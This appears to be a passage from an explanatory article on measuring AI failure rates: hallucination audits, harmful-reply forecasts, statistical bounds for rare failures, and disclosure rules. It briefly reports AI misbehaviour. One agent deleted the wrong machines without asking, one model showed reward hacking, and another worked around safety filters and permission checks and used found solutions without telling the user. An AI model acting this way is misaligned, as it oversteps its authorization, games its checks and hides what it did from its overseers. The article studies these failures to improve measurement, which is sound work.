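OpenAI had people check some of the grader's work, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement over a quarter of the claims makes an error rate of 4.5% uncertain. Comparisons between models are more reliable, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes on each.

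Rates from different system cards are harder to compare. Aigazine reports later OpenAI figures that put the error rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking at 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses, and that of GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. For GPT-5 Thinking, the rate per claim was three quarters lower than in the original card, but the rate per response was 50% higher. Better accuracy alone can't explain opposite changes of that size. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the way it counted claims or the model's settings.

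OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use a different test, which reruns conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

Users report only the errors they notice, so the test underrepresents falsehoods that sound plausible enough to escape notice. The test can also exaggerate progress since the earlier model, because some of that model's reported errors occurred by chance, and the same model would probably get some of those answers right on a second attempt.

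### Harmful replies per 100,000 turns

OpenAI has a more representative method for measuring how often models give harmful and dishonest replies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real conversations after one of the user's messages. A model that OpenAI has not yet released writes the next reply, and another model labels any misbehaviour. This gives a rate per 100,000 turns, where a turn is a user's message and the reply to it. After the release, the researchers label real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

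The method reduces the bias that arises when models recognise a test, because models took simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as they did real ones. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. This excluded temporary chats, business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. People may behave differently in temporary chats, so the rates may not apply there.

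Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for tests on deliberately difficult prompts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most errors of this size to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behave.

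For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. Of the kinds of prohibited content in the forecast, only two changed significantly from GPT-5.5. The table compares them with failure rates on difficult prompts:

| Subject | Failures on difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Forecast share of all turns, GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.6% → 5.2% | 0.05% → 0.07% |
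| Mental health | 18.0% → 0.9% | 0.03% → 0.02% |

For sexual content, the difficult prompts suggest a slight improvement, but the forecast for ordinary use is a 40% increase in errors. Both results are for the model without the product's other safeguards. A developer that relied only on the difficult prompts could have missed the increase.

The failure rate on difficult sexual prompts is about 75 times the forecast share of all turns. Much of this gap probably arises because the forecast is a share of all turns, and most conversations have nothing to do with sex. If 1% of turns were about sex, a rate of 0.07% across all turns would be 7% of the turns about sex. The average failure rate across all users can therefore be tiny even if a few users see frequent failures.

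Fixed tests and live measurements sometimes give similar results. OpenAI scored GPT-5-main 64% lower than GPT-4o on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users.

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can apply the same method to public ones. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the results with its private estimates. Williams and colleagues found that the WildChat forecasts were weaker but still informative.

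### Conversations about mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or heavy emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also describes an update to GPT-5 meant to improve the model's replies.

| Subject | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Estimated fall in inadequate replies in real use | Adequate replies on a difficult test, before → after |
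|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 50% → 97% |

The shares of users and messages estimate how often people show signs of distress or reliance, regardless of how well ChatGPT replies, so they are not error rates. OpenAI gives only the relative improvement for ChatGPT's replies in real use. A 65% fall could mean that inadequate replies to people in distress went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

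The definitions also vary within a row. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added together, because some people appear in more than one.

Such rare conversations are hard to detect, and OpenAI says its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. Suppose 100 of every million messages show signs of psychosis, the 0.01% in the table. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,090 alarms, only 8% of them correct. Counting the alarms would put the rate at 11 times its true value, so an estimate has to correct for false alarms and missed cases. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially.

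The responses are also difficult to judge. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of them and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

Improvement on the difficult test matched estimated improvement in real use more closely for suicide and self-harm than for psychosis and mania. On suicide and self-harm, failures fell by 61% on the test and by an estimated 65% in real use. On psychosis and mania, they fell from 73% to 8% on the test, a reduction of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use.

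### Fabricated citations in court

Some errors come to light because someone suffers the consequences. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions from around the world that found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Most cases involve fake citations. With some exceptions, he leaves out mere allegations, and he does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

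The list has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in spring 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 by late December. Charlotin listed 1,352 cases in April 2026, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 for June 4. The database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, when the company Vaquill checked it on October 12.

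A running total like this rises even when the problem is stable or shrinking. The database grew by about five cases a day between late December and early June 2026, and at about the same rate from June to October.

Even the pace is not an error rate. Before a case enters the list, a model has to invent a citation, the person filing the document has to miss it, and an opponent or judge has to notice. The court then has to discuss it in a decision, and Charlotin has to learn of that decision. The number of new cases is therefore

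new cases = filings drafted with AI × share containing a fabrication × share of those that end up on the list

Suppose people draft 100,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain a fabrication, and a quarter of those reach the list, adding 500 cases. If use triples the next year, the share with a fabrication falls to 1%, and a third of those reach the list, the yearly count doubles to 1,000 even though the error rate has halved.

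Nobody has a reliable count of filings drafted with AI, and detection is changing. Charlotin now offers an automated citation checker. Opponents and courts that use such tools will find more fabrications, while lawyers who use them before filing will submit fewer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, which could reduce the number of fabrications found in filings even if the models stay the same. Tests of legal research tools can measure an error rate because the testers know how many queries they made.

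The database is still strong evidence that fabrications get past people with a professional duty to check, and its total is a minimum. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that Charlotin's categories of error include invented cases, false quotations from real ones, misrepresented rulings and rulings that later decisions have overturned. Checking that each case exists would catch only the invented ones.

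Other collections of incidents have the same limits. In a trial before it started its daily benchmark, Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months. Some chatbots answered correctly days later, while others were still wrong. Full Fact also reported that Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

Individual cases are more useful for learning how a failure happens. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes an employee who authorized the model to delete three remote computers. The model couldn't find them under the names given, so it chose three others without asking, shut down their active processes and deleted working files. One report like this is enough to suggest a safeguard, such as requiring confirmation whenever the target of a deletion changes.

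### Why field rates and benchmark rates differ

GPT-5-thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of SimpleQA questions without web access, but made a major error in 4.8% of its answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. Search explains much of the gap. GPT-5-thinking failed to answer 45% of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5 with search.

Error rates also depend on the mix of questions. SimpleQA contains only factual questions. Writing and coding are among ChatGPT's most common uses, and many of those requests involve few facts that a grader could check. The broadcasters asked only about news, where a correct answer can become outdated overnight. Search helps less when it returns an old article or the assistant attributes a claim to the wrong outlet.

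The news audit's own figures of 81%, 45% and 20% show how much the strictness of grading matters.

Benchmark tables often report a model's scores at its highest reasoning setting, which may not be the one most people use. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort but ran its safety tests at the lowest settings, to reflect the vast majority of use. The news audit covered free versions, whose users may not get the settings that produced a developer's best scores.

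Field studies can give similar error rates when their definitions and products are more alike. OpenAI found a major factual error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses to typical ChatGPT prompts, and the journalists' audit found significant accuracy problems in 20% of news answers from free assistants in 2025. The match may be partly luck, because the audit covered four companies' products and used different questions and graders. But the large gap between the audit's 45% and the 4.8% for GPT-5-thinking does not mean that either measurement is wrong.

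## How to estimate a small failure rate and state its uncertainty

Every error rate measured in testing or real use is an estimate from a sample, and lower rates need larger samples to estimate. A few hundred outputs are enough to tell a 20% error rate from a 5% one, but they will probably contain no examples of a much rarer failure.

### When no failures appear

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve:

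(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 300 clean trials in a row would happen at most 5% of the time.

Medical researchers have discussed this "rule of three" since 1975. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a trial records no case of a particular side effect. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a test with no failures supports a failure rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

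Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many trials, and even one failure raises the number considerably:

| To support a failure rate below | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

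The medical software company Pieces Technologies claimed fewer than one severe error in 100,000. Supporting such a claim requires checking about 300,000 outputs and finding no severe errors.

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a developer plans 300 trials but, after a single failure, extends the test to 475 to try to meet the second column's standard instead. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass about 7.5% of the time, not 5%.

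### Intervals for rates near zero

The most common error bar for a proportion comes from the normal approximation, which treats the estimate as if it followed a bell curve:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, however many outputs the tester checked. With one failure in 100 outputs, the interval runs from about −1% to 3%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative.

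These 95% intervals also miss the true failure rate far more than 5% of the time. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no failures, which gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

The fault is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead considers each possible true rate p and includes it if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p. When there are no failures, this means

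p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84)

In *Humanity's First Exam*, most models got at least one correct answer in each of the 136 prompt families. With 136 successes out of 136, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.84/139.84, or 2.7%, so Kelly and colleagues report a 100% success rate with an interval of 97.3% to 100%. The rule of three gives a lower figure, 2.2%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while a two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end. Reports should state which kind of limit they use.

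Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the common methods on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. The usual 95% intervals rely on a normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. At 100 questions, these intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over success rates from 0 to 1, so it understates the problem near 0 and 1. Wilson intervals did well even on small samples, as did Bayesian intervals that start by assuming every success rate is equally likely. If a model answers all n questions correctly, the one-sided 95% Bayesian upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/(n + 1), practically the same as the rule of three.

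Bowyer and colleagues consider a third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, too wide, but Kaur recommends it for safety tests. For a claim that a product is safe, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

### Related prompts and repeated runs

These formulas all assume independent trials, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information about the failure rate than ten questions about ten different passages.

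Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed correcting for this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. Take two questions from the same cluster, such as the same passage, and multiply the amounts by which their scores differ from the overall average. Do this for every such pair, in both orders, and add up the products. Then

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + sum of products / n²)

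If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below gives the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
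|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Repeated answers to one question are not independent either. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance (the square of the standard error) of its average score is

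(variance between questions + average variance between answers to one question / K) / n

Raising K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding questions can bring the variance as close to zero as needed.

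In one extreme case, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 73 of 3,264 attempts on *Humanity's First Exam*. The ordinary formula, which treats attempts as independent, would give its success rate a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues report a margin of 1.5 points, which is wider because nearly all of the failures came from 11 prompts. That margin implies that the 3,264 attempts provided only as much information as about 370 independent ones.

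The margin comes from a clustered bootstrap. A program draws 136 families at random from the original 136, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the success rate for that draw and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. Because the program always draws whole families, related prompts stay together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions and their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which means the error bars should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

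Neither correction works when a test has no failures, because every bootstrap sample also has no failures and the clustered standard error is zero. Kelly and colleagues therefore switched to the Wilson interval for perfect scores. With few questions, clustered standard errors are too small even when there are some failures. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

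A tester with a clean result can at least work out how much the clustering could matter. Suppose 300 clean prompts come from 30 templates, with ten prompts each. If the prompts are independent, the bound is 1%. If all ten prompts from a template always succeed or fail together, there are really only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. For cases in between, Kaur divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

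1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 prompts count as 158, and the bound is about 1.9%. This is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clusters where the correlation is substantial. A clean test can't supply ρ, because all of its results are the same, so the value has to come from earlier tests that had failures.

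An attacker who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. To get a second trial, the tester has to restart the attack with a different attacker or random seed.

A report must also state what the numerator counts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) led to at least one response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many were harmful, so the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%.

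### Comparing two low rates

Showing that one low failure rate is lower than another takes more data than putting an upper bound on either. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. An upper bound of 1% needs only 299 prompts, provided the model fails on none of them.

Running both models on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt makes a small difference in failure rate much easier to detect. Suppose an old model fails 20 of 1,000 prompts, and a new model fails ten of those 20 and nothing else. If the tester treats the results as two separate samples, the difference of 1 percentage point has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so it could be chance. But the models differed on only ten prompts, and the new model did better on all of them. If the two were equally reliable,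 the probability of all ten favoring the same model would be 1 in 512, the same as ten coin tosses all landing the same way. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever practical, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A larger sample doesn't reduce grader errors. Suppose a model fails on 1% of outputs, and the grader flags 95% of failures but also 2% of good outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 good outputs. The reported failure rate would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flags would be false.

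If the grader's own error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The corrected failure rate here is (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With this grader, the reported rate is too high when the true failure rate is below about 29% and too low when it is above that. False flags are therefore usually the larger problem for a good model.

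The correction requires people to check a sample of the grader's decisions, and that sample adds uncertainty. Suppose they check 200 good outputs and find that the grader flagged four of them, or 2%. The Wilson interval for the false-flag rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The corrected failure rate is 2.3% at the low end of that interval and below zero at the high end. The result is therefore consistent with anything from no failures to a failure rate of 2.3%, even if the grader has marked a million outputs.

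Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. By their formula, a margin of half a percentage point on a 1% failure rate would require people to check about 3,400 good outputs, even if the grader scored unlimited outputs. If people judged a random sample of the model's outputs directly, they would need only about 1,500 for the same margin, so using a grader that looks accurate can require more human checking than using no grader.

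In practice, corrected rates often break down near zero:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative cases, so its correction could not produce a rate above zero if the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of cases.
- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of one of the grader's error rates rested on only three labelled examples for one catalogue of films. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue came out negative.

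*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one when the grader is poor. It also warns that using the same correction for two models can bias the comparison between them. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of one model's good outputs and 3% of another's, perhaps because of the second model's style, a single correction will make the second model look about a percentage point worse than it is.

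A grader that misses most failures makes the failure rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader in a commercial system that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found. If a grader caught a fifth of all failures, then even with no false alarms, zero flags in 300 outputs would support a failure rate below 5%, not 1%, because the bound becomes 3/(n × catch rate). Without human checks to establish the catch rate, zero flags put no bound on the failure rate. Medical reviewers face the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly side effects were monitored in a trial before they interpret a report of none.

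### Failures too rare to appear in a test

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three ignores how close each prompt came to causing one. One harmful request might have a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer and another a one in a thousand chance, even if the model refused both when tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures among far more requests than it tests.

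They first estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's own probabilities for a particular harmful answer. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts that for the riskiest queries

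ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line. To forecast how risky the riskiest of 100,000 queries will be, they find the score that one in 100,000 should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries fails once in 10^6 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast is that the riskiest of 10,000 queries will fail about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have shown no failures.

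Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten.

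Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time. They were right in 75% of cases.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers change their approach when they learn what works, and people find new uses for a new model. If the real queries include a kind of request that the test left out, the ten riskiest test queries are the wrong ones to extrapolate from. The method also assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the data. The experiments extended it by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones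 would require extending it by a factor of a million.

Sampling enough answers to measure a tiny probability is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by

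probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the real model gives harmful answers to a request once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate for the real model is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In the researchers' experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

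Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Grading errors could account for some of the 74%. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never gave a harmful one.

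Small changes in wording had a large effect on the failure rate. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. The worst of 25 rewordings, none meant as an attack, raised the chance to 19%. A precise estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate even for the same request in other words.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments used small models that do not reason before answering. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without building an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers that look likely to end in failure, which also requires reading the model's internal activity. A third approach searches for inputs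 that trigger the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest events this search often finds nothing, so the estimate falls to zero, which is dangerous because it looks like evidence that the model is safe.

### From a rate to a number of failures

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of responses gives the expected number of failures. Even a rate of 0.01% means 100,000 expected failures in a billion responses.

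A forecast of the number of failures should include the uncertainty in the failure rate. Three failures in 30,000 tested responses give an estimated rate of 0.01%, with a 95% interval from about 0.002% to 0.03%. For a billion responses, that interval gives a forecast of 21,000 to 290,000 failures. Even after 300,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound is 10,000 failures per billion responses. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per billion would take three billion trials with no failures.

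The expected number of failures is an average, so actual counts will vary around it. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, which averages one harmful answer a day. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days will have none, but only about 1 in 1,100 weeks will. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives a similar example for agents. With more than a billion people running them continuously, even a one in a billion chance of failure per run can produce many failures.

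### Why severity classes need separate rates

A single failure rate mostly measures the mildest failures, because they are usually the most common. In this invented example, a developer replaces version A of a model with version B:

| | Rate, version A | Rate, version B | Failures per billion responses, A | Failures per billion responses, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1% | 0.5% | 10 million | 5 million |
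| Severe | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| All | 1.001% | 0.51% | 10.01 million | 5.1 million |

The overall failure rate has almost halved, but severe failures have become ten times as common. A test of 10,000 responses would show the improvement clearly but would have a 37% chance of containing no severe failure from version B.

Estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of harm requires a separate sample for each. If a model is tested on 3,200 prompts, spread evenly over 16 kinds of harm, and never fails, the 95% upper bound on its average failure rate is about 0.1%. Each kind has only 200 prompts, so its bound is 1.5%. With 16 bounds, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 56%. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, a tester can replace the 3 in 3/n with about 5.8, which raises each bound to 2.9%.

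Severe failures also call for stronger evidence. Kaur derives the number of trials from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the failure rate is 0.01% (too high to release) or half that (acceptable). If releasing an unsafe model would be twice as bad as delaying a safe one, 13,862 trials without a failure would justify release. If it would be 100 times as bad, the tester would need 92,097. For the rarest and most catastrophic failures, Kaur concludes that no affordable benchmark is large enough, and that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence and say so.

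### When a measured rate applies to real use

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the inputs that matter, and few benchmarks meet that assumption. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 with each other but under 0.06 with the real messages. The real messages were mostly ordinary requests, so the benchmarks may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, but finding no failures on them puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

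A tester who knows the mix of real inputs can reweight the results to match it. Suppose a model fails 5 of 100 test questions about drug doses and none of 900 on other subjects. In a general chatbot where one question in 1,000 is about doses, the estimated failure rate is 0.005%. That estimate is very uncertain, because zero failures in 900 questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.33% on other subjects.

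Reweighting can't correct for inputs that the test leaves out. If 1% of real requests are in a language that nobody tested, the model could fail on all of them. A developer who ran 300,000 trials in other languages without a failure could claim only that the overall failure rate is below about 1%, not below 1 in 100,000. Another million trials in the same languages would hardly lower that bound, but 300 trials without a failure in the missing language would lower it to roughly 0.01%.

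## What developers disclose and what laws and standards ask for

A reader can't judge a small failure rate without knowing how many outputs the tester checked, how wide the margin of error is and how often the grader is wrong. Developers publish some of this in their system cards, but the details differ between companies and between tests in one card. European law will require some sellers of AI systems to declare an accuracy level, but not before December 2027. The Texas attorney general has already challenged a company over the hallucination rate it advertised.

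### What system cards report

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. The table compares two tests from that card with one from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and one from Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, an older model.

| Developer and test | Inputs | Form of the result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmful requests (September 2026) | Single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Share of requests, with a margin of error | Four earlier models on the same updated test |
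| Anthropic, factual recall (September 2026) | Public AA-Omniscience questions, without web search | Shares right, wrong and abstained | Earlier Claude models |
| OpenAI, factual errors (September 2026) | Conversations in which users had reported an error | Errors on those conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google, safety policies (November 2025) | Automated safety tests | Change in percentage points | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

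Google's format is the least informative about residual errors, because a fall of 5 percentage points could take a model's violation rate from 6% to 1% or from 40% to 35%.

OpenAI used to report the rate of factual errors in typical ChatGPT traffic, which is more useful than what it reports now. By that measure, GPT-5-thinking made a major error in 4.8% of answers. The card for GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include only one hallucination test, on cases flagged by users. Those cases are an older model's failures, so the test can't provide an updated version of the 4.8% figure.

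Anthropic's factual test shows why reports should include abstentions. Mythos 5.1 had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions) of 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the error bars. Anthropic explains that the newer model abstained less and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It would therefore have looked better than Mythos 5 if the card had reported only accuracy, and worse if it had reported only the error rate.

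Prompt counts are harder to find. Anthropic gives the sample size (904) and confidence level (95%) for a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, but for harmful requests it gives margins of error without the number of prompts. If these are 95% margins and the answers are independent, the margin of ± 0.73 points for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt implies about 3,600 answers, the ± 0.08 points for the same model on claude.ai about 28,000, and the ± 0.16 points for Opus 5 without a system prompt about 53,000.

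Those numbers should be similar if Anthropic used the same prompts each time. Perhaps it collected more answers per prompt in some cases, or allowed for related prompts in only some calculations. Part of the difference between two models could also come from their settings. Anthropic combines results with and without reasoning for models that let users switch it off, but Fable 5.1 always reasons before answering.

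Some of the margins are also unreliable when error rates are near zero. In the single-request test on child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt has a harmless response rate of 99.90% ± 0.15, which puts the upper limit at an impossible 100.05%. Results of exactly 100% or 0% have no margin. Wilson intervals would fix both problems.

A precise figure can have an unclear denominator. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, and counted how often a model used a solution without telling the user. It calculated this as a share of all tasks and as a share of the tasks in which the model found the solution. The sentence that reports a rate of 70.1% for Mythos 5.1 doesn't specify which share this is.

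The unit of counting matters just as much in real use. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds during a task. At 200 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 2% of tasks.

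### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that requires providers, usually the companies that develop AI systems, to declare how accurate their systems are. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it.

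Under Article 13, those instructions to the organization that uses the system must include the accuracy that the provider measured in testing and that users can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, judge creditworthiness or grade exams, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it sometimes gives wrong answers.

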